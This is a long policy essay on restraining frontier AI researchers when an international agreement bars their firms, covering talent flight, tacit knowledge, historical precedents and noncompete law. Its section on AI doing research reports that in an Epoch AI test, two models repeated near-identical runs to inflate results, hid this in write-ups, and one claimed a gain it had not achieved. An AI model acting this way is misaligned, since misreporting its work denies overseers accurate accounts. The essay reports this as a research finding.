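# Restrictions on frontier AI researchers whose firms are barred from frontier development

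## Why departing AI researchers become a concern when their firms must stop

Frontier development is the training of general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best that exist, and the research leading up to it. A few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and Britain and DeepSeek in China. Progress comes from more computing power, better data and better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. A government can count and guard the chips that provide computing power. But algorithms come from researchers, who take their practical knowledge of how to build these models with them when they change jobs.

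Some proposals would take frontier AI development away from companies and give it to a single international body. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They would require cloud providers to refuse any training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would later control the supply of chips as well.

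The proposal's rules for people cover only MAGIC's own scientists: background checks, "lifestyle monitoring", non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and noncompete clauses, which would bar scientists from similar AI projects after they leave. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside the legislation that would enforce the moratorium on others. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, proposes that MAGIC hire talented researchers from around the world, subject to security clearances and strict access rules, but it could hardly hire all of them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that worries about misuse may force them to recruit more selectively than they would like, and researchers rejected on security grounds would still have the same skills.

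### Why a ban on the firm leaves its staff free

An AI developer outside the joint project (an "excluded firm") would not have to close. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects an international agreement to bar companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from frontier research but let them keep running their existing models for customers. The engineers who run those models would still have their usual work. The frontier researchers might still be paid, but they could no longer do frontier research at the firm.

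Salary alone probably would not keep these researchers at an excluded firm. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers care a great deal about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. An excluded firm could match a rival's pay but offer very little of these. Some researchers also think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, since AI systems may take over more of the work of building AI. That belief gives them a reason not to wait out a ban of unknown length.

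The ban would not restrict departing researchers either. A company is legally separate from its employees, so an order forbidding it to train a model does not cover what a former employee does for someone else. Former employees are bound only by their contracts with the company, which weaken or end when they leave, and by laws that apply to everyone. Any further restriction would have to come from another source.

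As of December 2026, there is no joint project and no general ban on frontier development outside one. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to act, three years after co-writing the MAGIC proposal. That same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and asked for practical solutions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China, but the two countries have yet to adopt it. The United States instead has a "morally binding" commitment that company executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Görgen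 (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, governments would probably write rules on researchers in a hurry, by adapting existing law.

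### What the fullest draft agreement asks of people

The most detailed text on the subject comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group which holds that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. It would halt frontier development for everyone. A globally monitored development project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later. A halt would leave researchers no lawful employer for frontier work, whereas a joint project would leave them one, but the draft's rules on people could serve either scheme with little change.

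Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would let developers work outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. An international technical body classifies restricted research as either "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which may not continue. The body can move the boundary as the science changes, so a lawful project could become an offence within months.

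Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because a limit on chips alone would weaken over time. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a cluster of chips too small to worry about today could, within two years, do what now takes a cluster nine times its size.

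Paragraph 4 of the article is a do-not-assist rule, which bars states that join from helping banned research anywhere in the world. They must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish such research, supply it with controlled tools or chips, or help others to collaborate on it. Scher and colleagues have in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third; each of the three states would have to stop its own part of the work. But the paragraph applies to states, and the adjacent duty to prohibit and prevent such research covers entities within a state's jurisdiction. Whether that includes a citizen who has moved abroad depends on how each state writes its statute, and criminal law mostly applies only within a state's own territory.

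Article IX covers enforcement. Each state creates or empowers an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted, imposes penalties and receives reports of accidental discoveries. To reassure one another, the member states may also interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor their employment status, and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, including former AI research firms. As a precedent for monitoring employment, Scher and colleagues cite the center that kept Soviet weapons scientists in civilian work after 1994.

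The draft does not specify criminal sentences, but it requires penalties to be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter. Scher, writing alone in 2026, thinks prison terms are plausible. In a footnote to the draft, the team suggests that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

A week after the draft appeared, a colleague on the same team addressed the objection that non-member states could simply carry on, in a post MIRI published as *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* According to the post, "talent flight" makes every other part of the problem worse. Few people can advance the frontier, so even a handful who relocated would add disproportionately to the receiving country's capability. The states they left would worry about both the loss at home and the gain abroad.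 The post proposes do-not-assist duties that "travel with people and organizations", backed by the risk of arrest even for those who move to a non-member state. It also proposes that governments discourage travel to rogue states and that researchers be offered funded places in safer research, which would raise the amount a rogue state had to pay to recruit them.

The argument is plausible, but the post offers little evidence for it. It does not estimate how many researchers would move, and it cites no program that a few new arrivals transformed. The argument is also in tension with the post's larger claim that countries without advanced chips could not complete frontier training runs on any reasonable timescale. If that claim is right, a researcher who moves to such a country would have little computing power to work with.

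The two claims are consistent only if useful research needs few chips, which some evidence supports. Scher reports a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Proving an idea at full scale takes far more chips, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A few émigré researchers with modest equipment could therefore plausibly improve AI methods, but they would need someone with a great many chips to use those methods.

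### How many people matter

The burden of these measures would depend on how many people they cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the contributor lists that companies publish with their models: 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 each for three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708, which they raised to 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and others that give no usable count. Nearly half the total is therefore a guess, and the rest depends on whom each company chose to credit.

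A much smaller group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", is supposed to be critical. The support for this is one remark by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant budget of computing power to develop a frontier model. Luan had hired in this market and presumably knew it well, but his remark is an executive's judgment about whom to trust with that budget, which is not quite the same as a count of the people without whom the work would stop.

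The third figure, about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences, has no stated method. It may count people twice if they attend two conferences, and it includes students and specialists in subjects far from frontier training. Wider groups include around a million employees at the relevant hardware companies and tens of millions of people with some technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant to frontier AI.

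Which policies are practical depends on how many people they must cover. A government could negotiate with 150 people one at a time. It could keep a register of 5,000, much as it does for security clearance holders. Rules for 70,000 would amount to regulating a whole profession, though most of its members have never trained a frontier model and never will.

The small numbers also mean that compliance must be very high. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Treated roughly as a headcount, that is 50 to 500 people out of 5,000, a range that includes Luan's 150. These researchers would be scattered and probably not the best in the field, so they would not form a working laboratory on their own. Still, even if nearly everyone obeyed the ban, those who didn't could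 be enough to staff one if somebody gathered them in one place and gave them chips.

All of these counts assume that people do the research. AI companies are working to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert effort would then need computing power and a capable model, and restraints on human experts would be much less effective.

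### Open work abroad and covert work anywhere

"Talent flight" covers two fears that call for different remedies. One is that a researcher openly takes a job in a non-member state, where the work is legal. The employer may announce the appointment, and the home government knows where the researcher has gone. But it cannot act against the researcher there, since an arrest warrant matters only if the person returns or passes through a country that will honour it.

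Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO states and China have signed an agreement and some countries outside it retain much less, but not negligible, ability to develop frontier AI. Finke treats as typical the danger that one of these outside countries obtains enough chips to catch up, and would let members withdraw on four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of it. Recruiting a few well-chosen researchers might help such a country catch up sooner, and the agreement could then end as members withdrew.

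Such a country may already have AI researchers of its own. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States has the most AI talent, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. It would therefore matter a good deal which small states join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible home for MAGIC.

The other fear is that researchers will join a covert project to do banned frontier development, which may be inside a member state and may have that state's government behind it. A researcher would not have to emigrate or even resign to take part, and could keep a permitted job at an excluded firm while working on the covert project in the evenings. The law already prohibits this, but it is hard to detect. The two fears call for different measures, because travel restrictions do nothing about a covert project at home,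 and an informant inside that project is of little help against a foreign laboratory that recruits openly. The fears overlap where a member state secretly moves its own banned research to a non-member's territory, a possibility that the MIRI post also raises.

### Four questions and four researchers

Legal restraints on these researchers differ in whom they bind, what they forbid, how long they last and how breaches would be found. MAGIC's noncompete clause binds only people MAGIC has hired. It forbids them to work on similar AI projects after they leave, with no stated time limit. The lifestyle monitoring would presumably detect breaches, if it continued after the job ended. The draft agreement's do-not-assist rule binds states, and through their statutes the people those statutes name. It forbids a long list of acts, lasts as long as the agreement does, and relies on interviews, job monitoring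 and whistleblowers to find breaches. It could cover every researcher the noncompete misses, but it would also restrict what university lecturers can teach.

Hypothetical cases are the easiest way to see whom a tool binds. Suppose an agreement takes effect and four equally skilled researchers lose their frontier work on the same day.

- **The American in San Francisco** is a US citizen at a leading lab there.
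- **The Chinese visa holder** works at the same San Francisco lab, at the next desk, on a US work visa.
- **The Briton in London** is a British citizen at a London lab.
- **The Hangzhou researcher** is a Chinese citizen at a lab in that city.

The do-not-assist rule applies to all four wherever they go if their governments have all joined and their statutes all cover citizens abroad. If the statutes apply only at home, any of the four can escape the rule by going to a non-member state.

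The visa holder's position is the most complicated. This person is subject to American law as a resident and Chinese law as a citizen, and needs the job to stay in the United States. If the lab cuts its frontier staff because of the ban, the visa holder may have to leave the country, taking the know-how that the ban was meant to contain. If China has not joined the agreement, a visa holder who returns home would take it to a non-member state.

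## How much frontier capability travels in researchers' heads

How much the visa holder could help a new employer depends on what a person can take from a laboratory. This might be files, facts short enough to memorise, judgment built up from failed experiments, or part of a skill that only the team has as a whole. The distinction matters because a law that keeps files in the building doesn't stop researchers from using what they remember.

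The most valuable files are a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who has the weights can run the model the same day without knowing how it was made. Training code is less useful without the chips to run it, but it records thousands of small decisions that nobody could repeat from memory. Taking either is theft, and prosecutors have brought cases over it. It also tends to leave traces on company systems.

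Researchers can pass on a short finding in conversation without leaving a trace. One example, long since public, concerns how to spend a fixed computing budget. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra computing into a bigger model. Two years later a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that this correction cut the computing needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had been following the older advice. The DeepMind finding took hundreds of training runs to establish but fits in one sentence, and a researcher who leaves a firm could share a newer, unpublished one just as easily.

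Judgment is harder to describe. Most ideas in machine learning fail, some only after weeks of expensive computing, and papers rarely report the failures. A researcher who has watched a few hundred runs go wrong knows which ideas to skip and can often tell early that a run is failing. Some of this knowledge could be written down as a list of things that didn't work, but the rest is more like an experienced doctor's ability to recognize that a patient is sick.

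Some frontier capability is held by a team as a whole. A frontier training run needs people who prepare the data, people who keep tens of thousands of chips working together and people who can tell whether the result is any good. Few of them could do each other's jobs, and the group is effective partly because everyone knows whom to ask. One person who leaves takes very little of this capability, but thirty who already work together might take a good deal of it, so a ban that dissolved a whole research group on one day would create a risk that ordinary turnover does not.

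### What laser builders and bomb designers could not write down

The chemist Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people can only partly put into writing. "We can know more than we can tell", as he put it. People acquire this knowledge by doing the work, usually beside someone who already knows how. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, notes that Polanyi had a political purpose. He argued that governments should leave scientists alone because knowledge so personal could never belong to the state. For the same reason, a government would find it hard to contain AI expertise.

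The best-known field study is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). Collins, a sociologist, followed attempts to copy a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The laser suited the study because it was small, its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and it was easy to tell whether a copy worked. Collins interviewed people at every laboratory in the study and used visible differences between their lasers to trace who had learned what from whom.

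Nobody got a laser working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had a working one, and even contact was sometimes not enough. Collins gave Physics Today an example, decades later, of what the documents left out. The circuit diagram showed how the parts were connected but did not show how long the wires should be. Someone working from it would naturally put the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

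Two details matter for AI. A person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, so almost all of the skill moved with the person. And once somebody has noticed that the wire needs to be short, they can tell others in one sentence. Tacit knowledge can turn into an ordinary fact as a field matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the method for copying DNA. At first it worked only for the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

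In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from interviews with American weapons designers and the histories of other countries' programs that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". They argued that if the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Dennis, drawing on this and related research, reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

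In 1952 the United States government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers could read everything the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock over the tower it stood on. Inexperience was not the only cause, since the newcomers were also trying unfamiliar materials and designs, but the result is hard to explain if the documents contained everything that mattered.

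The case of the physicist Klaus Fuchs allows a rough comparison between acquiring a researcher and acquiring files. Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, which gave the Soviets his documents, and after the war he worked for the British. Both countries still had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans had learned. The Soviets took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and the British did not test a bomb until 1952. The two programs also differed in money and urgency, so the comparison proves little about which source was better, but it suggests that a country with a spy's papers or one well-informed physicist still has to build the industry itself.

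An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s offers some evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. According to Nautilus, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources, which they did credibly. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and experienced bomb designers calculated the result. The three had no tacit knowledge of their own, but they could draw on the designers' whenever they asked a question.

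Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That seems a fair reading, and it suggests that a realistic aim for restrictions on people is to gain time.

### Experts who changed sides

A. Q. Khan is the standard example of one person who took home the knowledge for a nuclear program. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He went back to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and within about a decade the country could make material for a bomb. Khan had files and memorised facts as well as experience, and nobody can say which contributed most, though the case is often told as a story about expertise.

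Later episodes suggest that the recipient matters as much as the expert. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's work. Khan later offered Libya a complete weapons system, and Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Iran, by contrast, appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, for help with the electronics of fast-acting detonators. Iran already had a weapons program, and one specialist could help fill a gap in it.

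Liang Mong-song's career in chipmaking fits the same pattern. He left his job as a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. By early 2015 Samsung was mass-producing chips with a new type of transistor, slightly ahead of TSMC. In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which had been struggling to get beyond 28-nanometre chips. By the end of 2019 SMIC was making 14-nanometre ones. Both companies already had factories, suppliers and thousands of engineers, and Liang credited a team of about 2,000 for the progress at SMIC. No one knows how fast either company would have moved without him, but the fact that both gained ground after hiring him suggests that he made a difference.

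### Ideas that need few chips and ideas that need many

AI researchers need neither uranium nor a factory, and many of their experiments take little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for two leading models. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, used the original papers to estimate how much computation each innovation's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

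The figure somewhat overstates what small laboratories can do. Barnett counts only the experiments that the papers report, which leaves out failed attempts and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The list also leaves out closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled in computing power each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A group with eight chips could have invented a good deal of what went into the models of 2024, but it might invent much less of what goes into the models of 2028.

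Such a group would also have trouble knowing which of its inventions mattered, because an invention's benefit can grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and measured how much less computing the transformers needed to reach the same performance. The saving was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training budgets of 2023 gave a saving of several hundred-fold. They conclude that two innovations whose benefit grows with scale, the transformer and a better balance of model size and training data, account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact multipliers deserve little trust, because they are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands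 of times smaller than the leading ones, but the finding that the saving grows with scale is more believable.

A researcher's ideas may be of little use to a program with few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available computing can make use of them, and any further improvement is wasted until more chips arrive. The paper makes this assumption to explore a limiting case, but the assumption illustrates the main objection to worrying about talent flight, which is that know-how is of little use without chips.

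On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea of this kind may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers cannot recognise it without spending heavily. In that case, only the people who saw the large runs know that it works. For a program with plenty of chips but no such people, one sentence from a departing researcher could replace a very expensive search. The most worrying move would therefore be to such a program. On this evidence, a move to a small state with neither chips nor experience would be much less worrying.

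Some receivers may not need to reach the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using a regression to divide differences in benchmark scores between computing power, progress shared across the field, and each developer's own efficiency. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of these differences. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold over the period, and proprietary techniques contributed about as much to such gains as shared ones.

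This can be reconciled with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models gained least from better algorithms, because the two teams measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text after pretraining, while Mertens and colleagues measured scores on an exam-style test, where careful fine-tuning and well-chosen data help a great deal. A covert project that wanted a useful model rather than the best one would care more about the kind of performance the test measures, and a researcher who has left a good lab can help improve that even at a project with a modest number of chips.

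Part of a company's advantage is stored in files rather than in researchers' heads. The "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues estimate includes datasets and "teacher" models, whose outputs developers use to train smaller ones. They also found that efficiency varies widely within companies, where models at the 90th percentile used computing about 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Even efficient companies evidently don't always produce efficient models, so having worked at such a company does not guarantee that a researcher can produce an efficient model elsewhere.

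### How rivals caught up

DeepSeek got close to the frontier with few people from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Hoover Institution, 2025), Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, to look up the people credited on the company's five main papers. They could trace the affiliations of 201. More than half, 111, had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

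Those 49 had about twice as many citations on average as the whole group, so the headcount may understate how much foreign experience mattered. But the data are shaky. OpenAlex places some authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which looks like a mix-up between people with the same name, so the true number with American experience could well be lower. The count also includes people who had no frontier know-how to bring. Of the 197 people listed on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance.

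Zegart and Johnston read their results as a warning that America trains talented people and then loses them. For restrictions on departing researchers, it matters more that the American affiliations were spread over 65 institutions in 26 states, with universities prominent among them. Time at a university teaches someone to do research, but it does not by itself reveal what OpenAI or Google learned from their largest training runs. Rules that kept every employee of the leading American labs from leaving would probably have done little to stop DeepSeek, which had its own chips and could read a large open literature. Still, DeepSeek seems to consider its employees' knowledge valuable, since it has reportedly held some of their passports.

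Researchers who left frontier labs to found their own companies caught up fast. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, raised about $700 million in its first two funding rounds, and released the first Claude model to customers in March 2023. Mistral was faster. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started it in Paris in April 2023, raised €105 million within a couple of months, and in September released a small model that outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size. xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023 with researchers from several leading labs, needed more hardware to compete at the top. It trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on a cluster with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

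These companies are the best evidence that a small group can take a lab's capability with it. But they are a selected sample, since people remember the start-ups that worked. They could also all openly raise money, rent or buy chips, and hire whomever they liked. A covert project could do none of this easily, and a laboratory in a non-member state might have the money and the freedom to hire but not the chips.

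### How fast the know-how goes stale

A researcher's knowledge loses value as the field moves on, and a simple calculation shows how quickly. Suppose better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. A researcher whose old lab was *L* years ahead of the new employer brings methods that cut the employer's computing needs by g^L. If the researcher first spends *T* years away from the work, the employer will have improved in the meantime by its own yearly factor, *h*. The saving that remains is

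g^L / h^T

Take *g* as 3, a lead of one year and one year away. If the receiving program improves as fast as the frontier did, so that *h* is also 3, the saving is 3/3, or 1, which means the researcher's secrets no longer save anything. If the program improves by only 1.5 a year, the saving is 3/1.5, or 2. The researcher can still halve its computing bill. The same sum for longer absences, and for a program that hardly improves at all, gives these figures:

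| Years away | Receiver improves 3× a year | Receiver improves 1.5× a year | Receiver improves 1.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 (no saving) | 2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | no saving | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | no saving | no saving | 2.3 |

Secrets stay useful longer to a rival that progresses slowly, which is a problem for any rule that makes researchers wait before taking a new job. A year's wait is more effective against a strong rival than a weak one, but the strong rival would soon have found the methods anyway.

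A ban would make this worse. If research outside the joint project fell to a small fraction of its former level, as Scher guesses it might, and states also stopped publication, most possible receivers would be close to the last column. A threefold saving would then take more than eleven years to wear off, so a more effective ban would keep the researchers it displaced worth recruiting for longer.

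The value of *g* is uncertain. The usual figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study of published language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate was 2.83. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1 a year for roughly the same period, 2012 to 2023. The newest of these estimates, from Mertens and colleagues, uses data up to March 2025. They found that shared progress cut the computing needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3 to 3.5-fold a year, depending on the exact dates used. A researcher who waits a year before joining the slower program would reduce the computing it needs by a factor of 1.4 if *g* is 2.1, or 2.3 if *g* is 3.5.

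The formula also assumes that the receiver's own improvements replace what the researcher knows. If they were entirely separate, the researcher's methods would add to the receiver's gains and never lose their value. The truth is probably in between, since different improvements evidently overlap a good deal but not completely. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements in one model, they got a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The formula leaves out judgment about how to run experiments, which presumably becomes outdated more slowly than any particular method.

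Rediscovery is only a good argument against restricting people while the field as a whole keeps advancing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets eventually catch up with those at the frontier as long as shared progress does not stop altogether, though proprietary methods could slow them a great deal. An agreement that restricted research and publication would aim to bring shared progress as near to zero as possible. The argument that secrets leak out anyway therefore fits the world of 2026 well, but would fit a world under such an agreement much less well.

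### When AI does the research

AI systems already do much of the work that frontier researchers used to do by hand. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people Clark meets at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley "now code entirely through AI systems". Clark co-founded Anthropic, and so has an interest in this claim but is also well placed to observe the change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports figures OpenAI published for its own research organisation, where AI agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, and the heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at list prices.

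The skill of writing training code has lost much of its scarcity value. If AI agents can do researchers' work, a government might not need to worry about who employs the researchers, but hours of agent effort are weak evidence of who had the ideas. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, cautions that the size of AI's contribution to AI research is hard to compare with human effort, and that reports favour successes.

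*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, or eight chips running for about two weeks, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting existing techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

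Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or left it out. A human expert had to review the work to discover that it had little substance. Newer models that had evidently been trained on the human paper still fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. The written method was not enough, much as a circuit diagram was not enough for Collins's laser builders.

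The test covered only one task, and both companies had released stronger models by the time Epoch AI published. Owen and Bye expect the scores to rise, since recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. For now, the test suggests that the scarce skill has shifted from writing code to choosing what to try and noticing when a result is false. People gain this judgment from failed experiments, and it is the part of their know-how that is hardest to confiscate or forbid.

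Automation also means that an OpenAI researcher who resigns gives up thousands of dollars' worth of AI help a day, which a new employer without a comparable model could not replace. The researcher might therefore be much less productive in a covert project than at OpenAI, unless the project had stolen a leading model's weights and had the chips to run it. Such a project would have many of the same agents as the lab it stole from, so its methods might improve quickly even with a small staff. Its leaders would still want a few people who could tell when the agents were wrong.

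## Noncompete clauses and garden leave

AI companies already use employment contracts to keep people with this kind of judgment away from rivals. A noncompete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor, or founding one, for a set period after leaving. Under garden leave, the company sends a resigning employee home for a long notice period, during which they may not work for anyone else. The company has to keep paying them because they are still an employee, but in many places it owes nothing to someone who is sitting out a noncompete.

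Noncompete clauses and garden leave rest on private promises that only the employer can enforce. The employer can ask a civil court for an injunction forbidding the new job, and anyone who defies it risks a fine or prison for contempt of court. The employer can also claim damages, though the loss from a researcher's departure is hard to measure. No police force or regulator looks for breaches, so a clause has little effect if the employer does not want to sue.

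Enforcing a noncompete clause in court can be slow. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case, Ms Tillman, a senior recruiter, left her firm on 30 January 2017 and announced that she would join a competitor, which her contract forbade for six months. The firm sued in April and won an injunction on 23 May, when more than half of the six months had passed. The Court of Appeal then set the injunction aside because the clause was so broad that it barred her from owning even a few shares in a rival. In July 2019 the Supreme Court deleted the words that made the clause too broad and restored the injunction, about two years after the six months had ended.

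### The law where the frontier labs are

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce noncompetes since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that keeps a person out of a "lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions. Section 16600.5, which took effect in 2024, makes such a clause unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. About a year after the law took effect, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported that lawyers disagreed about how far it reaches outside the state and that no California appeals court had settled the question.

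A California court would not enforce a noncompete against a researcher in San Francisco, whether the researcher is American or a Chinese national on a visa. Garden leave would do little to hold either of them, because most California employees can quit without notice and the company has no notice period to extend.

Other American states mostly allow noncompetes within limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule in 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them, but a Texas court struck it down that August before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeals on 5 September 2025, after its commissioners voted 3–1 to accept the judgment. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, said the rule would have ended thirty million existing contracts. He had voted against issuing it, arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power to do so.

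Noncompetes are void by default under English law, as under California law, but an English employer can enforce one by showing that it protects a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information or a stable workforce, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically lasting about six months. Courts uphold clauses longer than twelve months only in exceptional cases.

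An invalid clause can also restrict workers. The loser of a court case generally pays the winner's legal costs, and the department worries that workers who can't afford to lose in court obey clauses that a judge would probably throw out.

Britain may soon weaken these clauses. A previous government promised a three-month limit in 2023 but never legislated. The 2025 paper reopened the matter with options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban, and on 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, pledged a law to stop noncompetes from hindering hiring by promising start-ups. Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026) notes that the Budget put off the details until early 2027. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects companies to respond with more garden leave. The government may have foreseen this, since its AI minister also wants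 to look at long notice periods, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

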